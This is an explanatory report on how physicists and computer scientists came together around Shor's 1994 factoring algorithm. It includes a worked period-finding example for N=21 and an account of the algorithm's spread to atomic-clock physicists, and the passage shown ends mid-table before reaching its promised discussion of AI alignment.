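# How physicists and computer scientists built quantum computing together, and whether one result could draw researchers into AI alignment in the same way

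## What physicists and computer scientists each knew before 1994

Quantum computing is the study of computers that store and process information in quantum states, such as those of single atoms or photons. It is part of quantum information science, which also includes quantum cryptography and quantum information theory. Before 1994, only a small circle of enthusiasts worked in that field. In April 1994, Peter Shor, a mathematician at Bell Labs, worked out how a quantum computer could factor large numbers quickly. Within about a decade, quantum physicists shared conferences, a preprint archive, institutes and students with complexity theorists, the computer scientists who classify problems by the time or memory needed to solve them.

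This report is about what made the merger of physics and computer science in quantum computing work, and whether one striking result could draw researchers into AI alignment in a similar way. AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. It is difficult because training rewards behaviour that scores well, and a system can score well without pursuing what anyone wanted.

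Both questions depend on what the two disciplines already had in hand when Shor's result arrived.

### Amplitudes that cancel

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit, the unit of quantum information, is a two-state system that can be in a weighted combination of 0 and 1. Physicists call the weights amplitudes. Measuring a qubit gives 0 or 1, and the chance of each outcome is the squared size of its amplitude, so a qubit whose amplitudes are both 1/√2 gives each value half the time. The measurement leaves the qubit in the state matching the outcome, and the earlier amplitudes are lost.

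Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative. An ordinary bit that starts at 0 and is randomised twice, with even odds of 0 and 1 each time, can end at 1 by two paths. Each path has probability 1/4, so the bit ends at 1 half the time. For a qubit, the counterpart to the randomising step is the Hadamard transformation, which turns 0 into a combination with amplitude 1/√2 for each value. It turns 1 into the same combination, except that the amplitude for 1 is −1/√2. Multiplying the amplitudes along each path and adding the products gives the last column below.

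| Path | Ordinary bit: probability | Qubit: amplitude |
|---|---|---|
| 0, then 0, then 1 | 1/4 | +1/2 |
| 0, then 1, then 1 | 1/4 | −1/2 |
| Total for ending at 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

The qubit never ends at 1 because the two paths to 1 cancel, an effect called interference. Measuring the qubit between the two steps would destroy the interference, because the qubit would enter the second step as a definite 0 or 1. Only one path would remain, and the odds would be even again. A quantum algorithm has to make the paths to wrong answers cancel and the paths to right answers add up, and there is no general method for doing this.

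Describing n qubits takes one amplitude for every possible string of n 0s and 1s, or 2ⁿ amplitudes in all. For 300 qubits, that is more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe. Most such states are entangled, meaning that they can't be fully described one qubit at a time. The simplest example has two qubits with amplitude 1/√2 for 00 and 1/√2 for 11. Measuring either qubit gives a random bit, and measuring the other then gives the same bit. Results fixed in advance could explain this match, as they do for a pair of gloves split between two boxes. But when experimenters choose among different kinds of measurement on each side, entangled particles agree more often than any results fixed in advance would allow.

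### Efficient computation and the security of RSA

Computer scientists had meanwhile built a theory of which problems machines can solve quickly, without using any physics. Complexity theorists usually call an algorithm "efficient" if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time stays below some fixed power of the input's length. School multiplication is efficient in this sense, since multiplying two 100-digit numbers takes about 10,000 single-digit multiplications, and doubling the length of both numbers quadruples that. If an algorithm's running time instead grows tenfold with every extra digit, it is not polynomial, and a computer ten times faster can handle only one more digit in the same time.

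Complexity theory measures time on a Turing machine, a simple device that Alan Turing described in 1936, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. The extended Church–Turing thesis supports this choice. It claims that an ordinary computer can efficiently simulate any physically realistic computer. If that is true, complexity theorists don't need to consider what a computer is made of. The original thesis concerns only what machines can compute at all, and quantum computers don't contradict it. Computer scientists were "absolutely convinced" of the extended version, Shor told Zierler (2025) in *Peter Shor on the genesis of Shor's algorithm*.

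Cryptographers had found a use for problems that seem to lie outside polynomial time. RSA, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published in 1977, lets anyone encrypt a message with a public key, but only the key's owner can decrypt it. The owner multiplies two large secret primes and publishes the product as part of the key. Anyone who recovers the primes can read the messages. Multiplying two 100-digit primes is trivial, but finding the smaller one by trial division could require testing up to 10¹⁰⁰ candidates. Published methods for ordinary computers do far better than trial division, but their running time still grows faster than any fixed power of the number's length. Nobody has proved that a fast method is impossible, so RSA relies on the failure of many able people to find one.

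This was still the public position in early December 2026, despite rumours to the contrary. That September an Anthropic engineer, Stephen Weis, used the company's Claude model to adapt existing factoring software and factored an 896-bit number. Eisele's *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (2026) reports that the run took ten days and used about 30 years of graphics-processor time, and that the standard 2,048-bit keys are much larger. Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) describes rumours in late November that an AI laboratory had found a much faster way to factor. Stone's *Has AI Broken RSA-2048 Encryption?* (2026) found no public evidence of such a method. US agencies did confirm on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed findings affecting some cryptography in use, but the agencies named no algorithm.

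### Endicott House, 1981

People who wanted to connect physics with computation had few colleagues. Nearly fifty of them met from 6 to 8 May 1981 at Endicott House, an MIT conference centre in Dedham, Massachusetts, for the first Physics of Computation Conference. MIT and IBM organised it for physicists and computer scientists, two groups that "rarely rubbed shoulders", according to Garfinkel's *Tomorrow's Computer, Yesterday*. The participants included the physicists Richard Feynman, Freeman Dyson and John Wheeler, the computer pioneer Konrad Zuse, and Leonid Levin, a founder of modern complexity theory. Charles Bennett of IBM, who also attended, recalls in *Celebrating the 40-year anniversary of the Physics of Computation Conference* that none of the participants had the subject as a day job, and that people then saw quantum mechanics as a nuisance in computing because it caused noise that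 made tiny devices unreliable.

Much of the earlier work had been about heat. In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM showed that a computer must give off a little heat whenever it erases a bit. Bennett, whom Landauer hired in 1972, then showed that a computer can avoid this heat by working reversibly, so that each step can be run backwards. Reversibility later mattered for quantum computing too, because an isolated quantum system evolves reversibly and so couldn't compute anything if computation required erasure.

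According to *Quantum Algorithms, Architecture, and Error Correction* (2018), Paul Benioff, a physicist who also came to Endicott House, gave the first quantum description of a computer in a paper that its journal received in June 1979 and published in 1980. He wanted to know whether a quantum system could compute without dissipating energy. The Caltech physicist John Preskill points out in *Quantum computing 40 years later* (2021) that Benioff was not concerned with speed. Benioff's machine shows no interference at the end of any step, and an ordinary Turing machine can reproduce everything it does.

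Feynman raised the question of how many computing resources a simulation of physics needs. He at first refused to give the keynote, but agreed when the organiser, Edward Fredkin, let him choose his own subject, according to the extract from Garfinkel's article in *40 Years of Quantum Computation and Quantum Information* (2021). In the published talk, *Simulating Physics with Computers* (1982), Feynman required that the number of computer elements grow only in proportion to the region of space and time being simulated. An ordinary computer can't meet this requirement when it simulates quantum mechanics, because it must store an amplitude for every arrangement of the particles, and the number of arrangements grows exponentially with the size of the system. The Russian mathematician Yuri Manin had made the same count in a 1980 book. Feynman proposed building the simulator from quantum parts.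 He introduced the idea as what "you might call a side-remark", and left it to others to find out which quantum systems could simulate which.

Feynman spent far more of the talk ruling out the possibility that an ordinary computer with a source of random numbers could produce outputs with the right frequencies without storing the amplitudes. He used the example of two entangled photons, each of which passes through a crystal and comes out in one of two beams. When both crystals are at the same angle, the photons' outcomes always match. If nothing passes between the photons, each must therefore carry a fixed outcome for every angle. Outcomes for angles 90° apart must be opposite. So between 0° and 90°, in three steps of 30°, the outcome has to change at least once, and the outcomes at two crystals 30° apart can match at most two thirds of the time on average. Quantum mechanics predicts three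 quarters, and experiments confirm it.

The argument is good, but it proves less than the talk needed. It rules out only a computer whose parts, like the photons, work without communicating. An ordinary computer can let its parts communicate and reproduce the three quarters. Feynman had a strong intuition, but no proof, that such a computer must take exponentially long to simulate large systems. As Hayes (1995) observed, he was also asking what computing could do for physics, rather than the reverse. Preskill finds it baffling that Feynman, who later taught a course on the limits of computing machines, never told his class that quantum computers might be faster.

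### Deutsch's universal machine

David Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford, defined a universal quantum computer in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985). In a computer, as he defined it, the physical laws stay fixed and the program goes in as part of the starting state. Feynman's simulator did not meet this definition because its user would have to choose the laws that governed it. Deutsch described a machine that did, with a finite processor and an unlimited memory made of two-state elements. He showed that the usual Turing-machine operations, together with eight operations on a single qubit, could approximate any quantum transformation of any finite number of qubits, so one such machine could imitate all the others.

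He also asked what the machine would be good for, and the answer was discouraging. If the machine starts in an equal combination of N inputs and runs a program for some function f once, its final state contains all N values of f. Deutsch called this quantum parallelism. However, a measurement yields only one of the values. One could instead try to extract a single fact that depends on all N of them, but Deutsch proved that for programs of this form this succeeds with probability at most 1/N, so on average it saves no time over computing the values one after another.

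The quantum computer could still help people with deadlines. Deutsch imagined a forecast of tomorrow's stock prices that needs two computations of a day each. An ordinary processor would finish too late to be useful. The quantum computer would deliver the combined answer overnight half the time and report failure otherwise, and the investor would stay out of the market on the days it failed. A computer scientist who read this far would have learned about a remarkable new machine and then, a page or two later, seen a proof that its most remarkable feature did not make it faster on average.

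Deutsch also wanted to restate the Church–Turing hypothesis as a law of physics, and he believed that quantum computers favoured the many-universes interpretation of quantum mechanics. In *The Early Days of Quantum Computation* (2022), Shor disagrees with him about the many universes but thinks it significant that Feynman and Deutsch were both interested in the foundations of quantum theory. He suggests that physicists who had learned to calculate and avoid thinking about quantum weirdness may also have avoided thinking about uses for it.

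### Bennett as go-between

The other line of work came from cryptography. It began in October 1979, when Bennett swam up to Gilles Brassard, a computer scientist from Montreal, off a beach in San Juan, Puerto Rico, where both were attending a conference on theoretical computer science. According to Quanta Magazine's *Quantum Cryptography Pioneers Win Turing Award* (2026), Bennett began without introduction to describe a scheme for unforgeable banknotes, which his friend Stephen Wiesner had devised in the late 1960s. Each note would hold particles in secret quantum states, and a forger who measured them without knowing how they had been set up would disturb them and lose the information. Bennett had tried for a decade to interest other people in the idea.

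In 1983 he and Brassard found a better use for the same disturbance. In their scheme, BB84, one person sends another a stream of photons, each carrying a random bit in one of two encodings. The receiver guesses an encoding for each photon. Afterwards the two compare encodings in public and keep the bits for which they used the same one. An eavesdropper has to guess too, and wrong guesses introduce errors that the two can detect. The shared bits then serve as a secret key. Unlike RSA, the scheme doesn't depend on any mathematical problem being hard.

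Few people took notice, so Bennett and Brassard built a prototype. Their team had no budget and little laboratory experience. They bought black velvet from a fabric shop to keep out stray light, and in October 1989 they sent a key across 30 centimetres. In 1993 the two of them and four colleagues described quantum teleportation, a way to transfer the state of one particle to another using entanglement and an ordinary message. The six included both physicists and computer scientists, so the two disciplines were already collaborating a year before Shor's algorithm, though on a very small scale.

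Bennett was a go-between for the two fields in these years. Deutsch thanks him in his paper for pointing out that the Church–Turing hypothesis has physical significance. In the late 1980s Bennett spoke about BB84 at Bell Labs, with Shor in the audience. Working at IBM helped, because he could walk down a hall there between people working on the physics of hardware and people working on the mathematics of computing, as he told IBM Research in *Like the information in a dream*. But there was a limit to what a go-between could do. After the Bell Labs talk, Shor thought for a while about whether one could prove BB84 secure, and gave up because he could not see how to put quantum mechanics into a form in which such a proof was possible. Yet Shor had more training in physics than most computer scientists, having taken several courses in it at Caltech.

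### A machine without a problem

Complexity theorists took up the subject seriously only in the early 1990s. In 1992 Deutsch and Richard Jozsa published the first quantum algorithm to beat the known classical ones. It decides whether a function gives the same output for every input or gives 0 for half the inputs and 1 for the other half. The advantage holds only if the answer must be certain, since a classical computer that samples a few inputs at random will almost always be right.

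Ethan Bernstein and his adviser Umesh Vazirani, at Berkeley, closed that gap in 1993. They showed that one quantum Turing machine could simulate any other efficiently, and that the amplitudes needed only modest precision. A computer that required infinitely exact amplitudes would have been physically unrealistic. They also constructed a problem that a quantum machine solves faster than any classical machine, including those that use randomness, by more than any polynomial factor. This was the first formal evidence against the extended Church–Turing thesis. It was not a refutation, because the problem involved a black box, a function that the machines could query but not inspect. In the same year, Andrew Yao reformulated the theory in terms of circuits.

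Vazirani valued such work for showing "in a quantifiable way" how quantum physics differs from any classical model (quoted in Preskill's *Quantum error correction gets real*, 2026). Few of his colleagues were drawn to it. Daniel Simon submitted another quantum algorithm to the main spring conference in theoretical computer science for 1994, but the programme committee rejected it. Shor, who sat on the committee, told Zierler that people thought such papers were "crazy" because the model was completely impractical and had nothing to do with real life, "and nobody understood it".

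Physicists also had reasons to work on other things. Feynman had proposed one clearly useful task for a quantum computer, simulating quantum systems, but he had only conjectured that it would work, and there was no detailed algorithm or machine to run it on. Complexity theorists could regard simulation as a problem for physicists. Outside physics, quantum computers had been proven better only at puzzles their advocates had designed to show an advantage.

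Shor heard Vazirani speak at Bell Labs in 1992 and understood the talk better than other computer scientists did because he had taken physics courses. He then went to the library to read the few earlier papers. Bernstein and Vazirani's problem seemed to him "rather contrived", and he began to look for a real one without telling anyone.

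## Shor's factoring algorithm

Shor made no progress in his search for a practical problem until he read Daniel Simon's paper as a member of the committee that rejected it for the 1994 Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC). Simon's problem had no more practical use than the earlier ones, but his method for solving it contained most of what Shor needed.

### Simon's problem

According to a story Shor has heard, Simon set out to prove that quantum computers were no more powerful than ordinary ones, and found a problem that showed the opposite. The problem involves a black-box function f, which turns each string of n bits into another string. In the version Bacon gives in *Simon’s Algorithm*, two different inputs give the same output exactly when they differ at every position where a hidden string s has a 1, and nowhere else. If s is 110, for example, then 000 and 110 share an output, and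 so do 001 and 111. The task is to find s.

An ordinary computer can do little except query f until two outputs match. For strings of 100 bits, that takes around 2⁵⁰ queries, or about a million billion. A quantum computer queries f once on a combination of all the inputs and then applies the Hadamard transformation to each input qubit. Two inputs that share an output act as two paths to each possible result, and the paths cancel whenever the result has an odd number of 1s in the positions where s has a 1. If s is 110, for example, the first two bits of the result always agree. Each run gives one clue about s, and slightly more than 100 runs usually give enough clues to work out all 100 bits. Simon proved in *On the Power of Quantum Computation* that no classical machine can come close to this number of queries.

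Shor told Zierler in a 2020 interview that the STOC committee saw the paper as an incremental improvement on Bernstein and Vazirani's result. He also said that he had always regretted not bringing the paper up and "jumping up and down" for it. But in his 2022 memoir, he wrote that the committee rejected it "despite my arguing for it". The two accounts, both given more than 25 years after the discussion, are hard to reconcile.

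Simon's result was stronger than Shor's in one respect, because Simon could prove that classical machines needed exponentially many queries, and Shor had no such proof for factoring. But Simon's proof depends on the black box. A machine that could read the program for f might find s some other way, and nobody had any use for s. Shor wrote in *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer* that Simon's problem "looks quite natural", though in the memoir he called it contrived. Factoring needs no black box, since anyone can write down the function involved. Mathematicians had also wanted to factor numbers quickly long before anyone thought of a quantum computer, so nobody could suspect Shor of designing the problem to suit the machine.

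### Discrete logarithms first

In his slides for a talk, *The Discovery of the Factoring Algorithm*, Shor says he took two ideas from Simon, periodicity and the Fourier transform. A Fourier transform breaks a signal into its frequencies, which show how often the signal repeats. Simon's hidden string is a kind of period, because flipping the bits it marks leaves the output of f unchanged. The Hadamard transformations amount to a Fourier transform for strings of bits. Shor knew that periods also mattered in the discrete logarithm, a famous problem from cryptography.

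That problem starts with a prime P and a number g. It is easy to raise g to an exponent and find the remainder after dividing by P, but hard to recover the exponent from the remainder. If P is 11 and g is 2, the remainder 9 comes from the exponent 6, since 2⁶ is 64, or 5 × 11 + 9. When P has hundreds of digits, nobody knows a fast way to recover the exponent on an ordinary computer, and several cryptosystems depend on that difficulty.

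Suppose someone publishes y, the remainder of gᵏ, and keeps k secret. The function gᵃ ÷ yᵇ, computed with remainders throughout, equals gᵃ⁻ᵏᵇ. Adding k to a and 1 to b therefore leaves its value unchanged, so anyone who can find how the function repeats can find k.

Simon's inputs lie on the corners of an n-dimensional cube, with two positions in each direction. The inputs to Shor's function lie on a two-dimensional grid with P − 1 positions in each direction, whose opposite edges join to form a torus. The two shapes need different Fourier transforms, and the step from one to the other was not obvious. Shor first solved a special case that ordinary computers could already handle, but his method was completely different from the classical one, which encouraged him to continue. He solved the general case by realising that he could use a transform somewhat larger than the grid. He worked on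 the problem part time for several months.

In April 1994, Shor told a few colleagues about his discrete logarithm algorithm, and one of them, Jeff Lagarias, found a small error that was easy to fix. Shor then presented the algorithm on a Tuesday at Henry Landau's seminar at Bell Labs. That weekend Vazirani telephoned to ask how Shor could factor on a quantum computer, because the news that reached Berkeley was about factoring instead of discrete logarithms. Shor had solved factoring too since the talk. There is no formula for converting an algorithm for one problem into an algorithm for the other, but an advance on either has usually led to a similar advance on the other before long.

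Simon's paper was eventually accepted at the Symposium on Foundations of Computer Science (FOCS), the autumn counterpart of STOC. He and Shor both presented their work there in November 1994, and Simon's paper comes directly before Shor's in the proceedings. Alexei Kitaev, who could not get Shor's paper in Russia, worked out a different proof of Shor's result.

### From factoring to finding a period

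Most of the algorithm is ordinary arithmetic that a classical computer can do. To factor N = 21, for example, the algorithm starts with a base that shares no factor with 21, such as 2. Successive powers of 2, divided by 21, leave the remainders 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 11, and then 1 again. The remainders repeat every six steps, so the period r is 6.

If r is even, let h be the remainder halfway through the cycle. Then h² leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by N, so N divides h² − 1, which equals (h − 1)(h + 1). N can't divide h − 1, because the remainders don't return to 1 until the end of the cycle. If N doesn't divide h + 1 either, it shares a factor greater than 1 with each bracket, and the greatest common divisor of N and either bracket is a factor of N other than 1 and N itself. Euclid's method finds this divisor quickly, even for very large numbers.

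Some bases fail. Base 4 has period 3 for N = 21, so there is no halfway point. Base 5 has period 6, but its halfway remainder is 20, and 20 + 1 is 21, which gives no smaller factor. Of the twelve bases from 1 to 20 that share no factor with 21, six work. A random base succeeds at least half the time for any odd N with two or more different prime factors, so a few attempts are normally enough.

Gary Miller had published this reduction in 1976. It did not help factor large numbers, because finding r was just as hard. A classical computer can work out any single power quickly by repeated squaring, but r may have hundreds of digits, and going through the powers one at a time until they return to 1 would take far too long. Shor's algorithm needs a quantum computer only to find r.

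### Finding the period of the powers of 2

The quantum computer holds an exponent x in one set of qubits, or register, and the remainder of 2ˣ in another. *Shor's Quantum Factoring Algorithm* gives the usual rule that the number of values the first register can hold should be a power of 2 between N² and 2N². For N = 21 the limits are 441 and 882, so the first register has nine qubits and can hold values from 0 to 511. The second register needs five qubits.

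A Hadamard transformation on each of the first register's nine qubits puts the register into an equal combination of all 512 values of the exponent x.

**Compute the powers.** The computer then works out the remainder of 2ˣ in the second register for all 512 values of x at once. This step uses Deutsch's quantum parallelism and requires more computation than any other part of the algorithm. Each operation has to be reversible, and any leftover working bits would spoil the later interference. Shor cleared them with Bennett's method, in which the computer copies the answer and then runs the calculation backwards.

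Suppose that someone measures the second register and finds a 2. (The algorithm works without this measurement, but it makes the explanation simpler.) The first register is left with the exponents that give a 2, which are 1, 7, 13 and so on up to 511. All 86 have the same amplitude. The period is the gap between them, but measuring the first register now would give only one of them at random, such as 211. Running everything again would probably give a different remainder and an unrelated exponent. Deutsch had met the same difficulty in 1985.

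**Apply the quantum Fourier transform.** The amplitudes in the earlier examples were positive or negative numbers. In general, an amplitude is like an arrow with a length and a direction, and a minus sign rotates it by half a turn. The quantum Fourier transform turns each exponent x into a combination of all the values c from 0 to 511. The arrows in this combination all have the same length, and the arrow for c is rotated by xc/512 of a full turn from a fixed starting direction.

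The remaining exponents are 6 apart, so for any given c, consecutive arrows differ by 6c/512 of a turn. At c = 427 this is 5.004 turns, so the 86 arrows point in nearly the same direction and add up to a long one. At c = 43 it is 0.504 turns, so each arrow almost cancels the next. The chance of measuring 427 is about 11%, and the chance of measuring 43 is less than one in 50,000. Starting the exponents at a number other than 1 would turn all the arrows for a given c by the same amount and leave their total length unchanged, so after the transform these chances depend on the gap between the exponents but not on their random starting point.

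Shor compares the quantum Fourier transform to a diffraction grating, which uses interference to send each wavelength of light to a different spot. The transform uses interference to separate periods in the same way. It also requires few operations. On nine qubits it takes nine Hadamard transformations and 36 two-qubit operations, and the total grows only with the square of the number of qubits.

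The measurement is most likely to give a value of c close to a multiple of 512/6, or about 85.3, because the arrows line up best there. Six values account for nearly four fifths of the runs, and most of the other runs give a value close to one of the six.

| Measured value c | Share of runs | c/512 is close to | Candidate for r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 0 | none |
| 85 | 11% | 1/6 | 6 |
| 171 | 11% | 1/3 | 3 |
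| 256 | 17% | 1/2 | 2 |
| 341 | 11% | 2/3 | 3 |
| 427 | 11% | 5/6 | 6 |

**A classical computer recovers r by continued fractions.** In the worked example in *An Introduction to Quantum Computing for Non-Physicists*, the measurement gives 427. The computer looks for a simple fraction close to 427/512. It divides 512 by 427, which gives 1 with 85 left over, then 427 by 85, which gives 5 with 2 left over, then 85 by 2, and so on. Stopping after each step gives the fractions 1/1, 5/6, 211/253 and finally 427/512. The period must be smaller than 21, so the best candidate is 5/6, and r is 6.

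A large enough register makes this step reliable. Two different fractions with denominators below N are more than 1/N² apart. If the register holds more than N² values, a measured value nearest to a peak is within 1/(2N²) of the right fraction, and no other fraction with a denominator below N can be that close. A smaller register may fail completely. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) shows that with 16 values, no outcome gives a period of 6.

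Some outcomes are less useful even with a large enough register. The value 171 leads to 1/3, because the true fraction, 2/6, reduces to 1/3. The computer can detect this because 2³ leaves a remainder of 8, not 1. It then tries small multiples of 3 or starts again.

With r equal to 6, the halfway remainder is 2³, or 8, so the brackets are 8 − 1 = 7 and 8 + 1 = 9. The greatest common divisor of 7 and 21 is 7, and that of 9 and 21 is 3, which gives 21 = 7 × 3.

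The same steps work for numbers of any length. In *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues used AI agents to write a machine-checked analysis for 2,048-bit RSA numbers. In their calculation, each attempt fails at most half the time, so the chance that three attempts all fail is at most one in eight. The hardware is much further behind. *Demonstration of Shor's factoring algorithm for N=21 on IBM quantum processors* (2021) still dealt with the number 21, whereas a 2,048-bit number would need 22,593 qubits even in the design for cat qubits.

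### Growth in running time

The best classical method for large numbers, in 1994 and in late 2026, is the number field sieve. Cook (2026), in *Las Vegas, Monte Carlo, and Integer Factorization*, gives its running time as roughly

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)),

where ln is the natural logarithm and the constant 1.923 is exact only in the limit of very large N. This grows more slowly than an exponential in the length of N but faster than any polynomial. Shor's algorithm, with school multiplication, takes a number of steps that grows as the cube of the length. Faster multiplication methods bring this down to little more than the square.

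The table shows how much the work increases relative to a 1,024-bit number, according to the sieve formula and the cubic rule. It compares only growth, and each step will almost certainly be slower on a quantum computer than on an ordinary one.

| Length of N | Number field sieve | Shor's algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 bits | 1 | 1 |
| 2,048 bits | about 1 billion | 8 |
| 4,096 bits | about 10²¹ | 64 |

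By the same formula, a 2,048-bit number would take tens of billions of times as much work as the 896-bit number that Weis factored in September 2026.

### What Shor did not prove

Shor proved that a quantum computer can factor integers in polynomial time, but he did not prove that an ordinary computer can't. He wrote only that nobody had yet found a polynomial-time algorithm for factoring or discrete logarithms on an ordinary computer, despite extensive study. If someone found one, Shor's algorithm would still be correct, but it would no longer show any great advantage for quantum computers. Popular accounts often miss this. For example, MIT News' *It's a weird, weird quantum world* (2023) describes the discrete logarithm problem as "unsolvable by classical means". An ordinary computer can solve it given enough time, but nobody knows whether it can do so quickly.

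Mathematicians made progress on classical factoring in late 2026, though mostly on what they can prove about it. The usual running time for the number field sieve depends on unproven conjectures. Cook describes a new paper from Google Research that proves a running time of the same general form without them, but with a much larger constant, so the method is slower than the sieve. Rousseau (2026), in *Deterministic Factoring in Time Nᵒ⁽¹⁾*, gave a computer-checked proof for a method that makes no random choices. For large enough N, it takes fewer steps than any fixed root of N, such as the hundredth, but it still does not run in polynomial time. The previous record was about the fifth root. The Anthropic paper at the centre of that November's rumours did not advance classical factoring. Ferreira (2026), in *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies*,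 reports that it concerned theoretical attacks on post-quantum algorithms, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

Shor's result is also little evidence that quantum computers would speed up other computations. His slides list the belief that they would speed up every computation as a misconception. They save time only where an algorithm can drastically cut the number of steps, as Shor's does by exploiting a hidden period. In his 2020 interview, he said researchers had found few problems on which quantum computers had a clear advantage, with simulating molecules and materials among the most promising.

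### Why three disciplines took notice

Computer scientists had the most at stake intellectually. Shor pointed out that they trusted the extended Church–Turing thesis from experience, because every proposed counterexample had failed. Most of these were analogue machines based on classical mechanics, which could solve hard problems quickly only with exponentially precise parts or an exponential amount of energy. Quantum computers need precision too, but the number of digits has to grow only as the logarithm of the input length, so this objection did not apply. Shor thought computer scientists had come to forget that computation depends on physics. One version of the thesis even used the word "reasonable" to describe computing devices where his own used "physical".

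After April 1994, anyone who believed that factoring was hard for ordinary computers had to conclude either that the thesis was false or that physics somehow ruled out large quantum computers. If the thesis were true and large quantum computers were physically realistic, ordinary computers could factor efficiently. A sceptic could dismiss Bernstein and Vazirani's black-box evidence as an artefact of the setting, but factoring was much harder to dismiss, because computer scientists themselves regarded it as difficult. Shor told Zierler that the result "shook the very foundations of computer science", although it made no difference to the field's practical work.

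Cryptographers had a more concrete worry, because Shor's two algorithms broke both RSA and the main alternatives to it, which relied on discrete logarithms. They could not fix the problem by using longer keys. Longer keys help against the number field sieve because they increase an attacker's work far more than the owner's. But the slowest step in Shor's algorithm is computing large powers with remainders, which is also how the owner of an RSA key decrypts a message, so doubling the key length makes both jobs take about eight times as long. Shor even speculated that faster quantum multiplication could one day make breaking RSA quicker, for long enough keys, than encrypting with it on an ordinary computer. The only remedy was to replace the ciphers, and the threat was not urgent as long as nobody could build a quantum computer capable of running the algorithms.

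Shor's algorithm gave physicists a new use for quantum mechanics, and its central step was a form of interference they already knew from optics. It also supported Feynman's unproved conjecture that ordinary computers can't simulate quantum systems efficiently. Shor observed that any efficient general method for simulating them could simulate a quantum computer running his algorithm, and so factor large numbers in polynomial time. The failed attempts to factor quickly therefore became evidence for Feynman's conjecture, whether or not anyone ever built a quantum computer.

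Physicists were also best placed to judge whether anyone could build a quantum computer. Shor acknowledged in his paper that nobody knew how, and that the hardest obstacles were probably achieving the accuracy needed over many steps and decoherence, the loss of quantum behaviour through unwanted interaction with the surroundings. Both problems would get worse as the machine grew. Shor told Zierler that for the first few years everybody was "completely convinced that it was not doable".

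## How the result reached the laboratory, 1994 to 1995

In April 1994, most of the physicists who could control single atoms had never heard of quantum computing. One group of them heard about Shor's algorithm that year at an atomic physics conference, one of several meetings planned for other purposes where the algorithm became the main news. By one member's account, the group was collecting data on a quantum logic gate, the basic component of a quantum computer, before the end of the year.

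### From Bell Labs to Santa Fe

The first people to hear of the algorithm, including Lagarias and Vazirani, had the training to check it quickly themselves. They needed no equipment, and much of the argument was number theory that specialists already knew.

Shor recalls that the news "spread like wildfire" after Vazirani's telephone call. Later in April he met Bennett and John Smolin at Columbia University's Theory Day, a meeting on theoretical computer science. He explained the algorithm to them, and Bennett told him about teleportation. The organisers of a number theory symposium at Cornell then gave Shor a last-minute slot on Monday 9 May. His abstract, Shor (1994), *Factoring in Polynomial Time on a Quantum Computer*, says it is too early to know whether quantum computers will be practical. Someone forwarded it to the cypherpunks, a mailing list for people interested in cryptography and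 privacy, and asked for comments on its "veracity".

So many people asked for the paper that Shor began sending out copies before he had finished it. He thinks this may have been a mistake, because he was still answering questions about errors in early drafts long after he had fixed them.

In mid-May the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico held a five-day workshop on complexity, entropy and the physics of information. Shor could not go, so Vazirani presented the algorithm to about 40 physicists and mathematicians. The journalist Tom Siegfried attended, and his Science News account, *Shor’s code-breaking algorithm inspired reflections on quantum information*, quotes Vazirani calling the algorithm "a truly dramatic result" that solved the first really useful problem for a quantum computer. Artur Ekert, an Oxford physicist who had invented a form of quantum cryptography based on entanglement, pointed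 out that quantum cryptography could replace the keys that Shor's algorithm would break. Rolf Landauer objected that noise would ruin any long computation.

But according to Siegfried, the participants were more deeply concerned with what quantum physics means. Wheeler asked why there is a quantum world, and on the last day a general discussion of measurement ended without agreement. Much the same mixture of interests had brought Feynman and Deutsch to the subject. The participants were not yet people who would go home and build something.

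### Ekert and the atomic physicists

Ekert found that audience that summer at the International Conference on Atomic Physics in Boulder, Colorado. Daniel Kleppner, an atomic physicist at MIT, had heard him speak and recommended him to the conference. Wineland (2013) recalls in *Nobel Lecture* that the subject was new to most of the people in the room. Ekert described Shor's algorithm and asked how one might build a machine to run it. The audience's enthusiasm amazed him, and he told NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that he had felt he was "preaching to the converted". His lecture appears in the conference proceedings as *Quantum Computation* (1995).

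Ekert also wrote a longer exposition for physicists with Richard Jozsa, who had worked with Deutsch on the 1992 algorithm. *Quantum computation and Shor's factoring algorithm* appeared in *Reviews of Modern Physics* in 1996, but experimenters were citing it before then. It introduces complexity theory, explains Shor's algorithm and discusses experiments that might help to implement it.

Physicists needed this kind of translation because a computer scientist can define a logic gate by a table of inputs and outputs, and an experimenter can't work out from the table what to do to an atom. When Wineland's group at NIST described their own gate in 1995, they cited Ekert and Jozsa for a physical description, in which one system changes in a way that depends on the quantum state of another. Atomic physicists knew how to look for such an interaction.

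NIST held a workshop in Gaithersburg, Maryland, in August. Charles Clark, a physicist there, had started organising it in late spring, when people were discussing Shor's result by email. Unlike the other meetings of 1994, it took place because of the factoring algorithm. Ekert helped to organise it, and physicists, mathematicians, computer scientists and people from the intelligence agencies came. Clark calls it the first major workshop in the field. A handful of people had started a smaller series in Turin a year or two earlier. Shor remembers the Turin workshop of October 1994 as the second or third, and says that the series eventually outgrew its venue.

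In November Shor spoke in Texas at a successor to the Endicott House conference. A few days later he presented his paper at FOCS, which for computer scientists was the formal publication of the result. By then two physicists who had heard Ekert speak in Boulder had nearly finished a design for the hardware.

### What atomic clocks had already solved

Work on atomic clocks had prepared the physicists in Boulder well. An atomic clock keeps time by tuning radiation to the exact frequency that makes atoms jump between two energy levels. To check the tuning, physicists put the atoms into a combination of both levels, wait, and see whether the radiation is still in step with them. The two levels can serve as the 0 and 1 of a qubit, and both a good clock and a quantum computer need combinations that last.

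David Wineland had worked on clocks at NIST's Boulder laboratory since 1975. His group used ions, or electrically charged atoms, because electric fields can hold them in a vacuum, away from anything that would disturb them. To make better measurements, the group and its competitors had between them already developed most of what a quantum computer would need from its qubits.

| Need in a clock | What physicists had achieved | Use in a quantum computer |
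|---|---|---|
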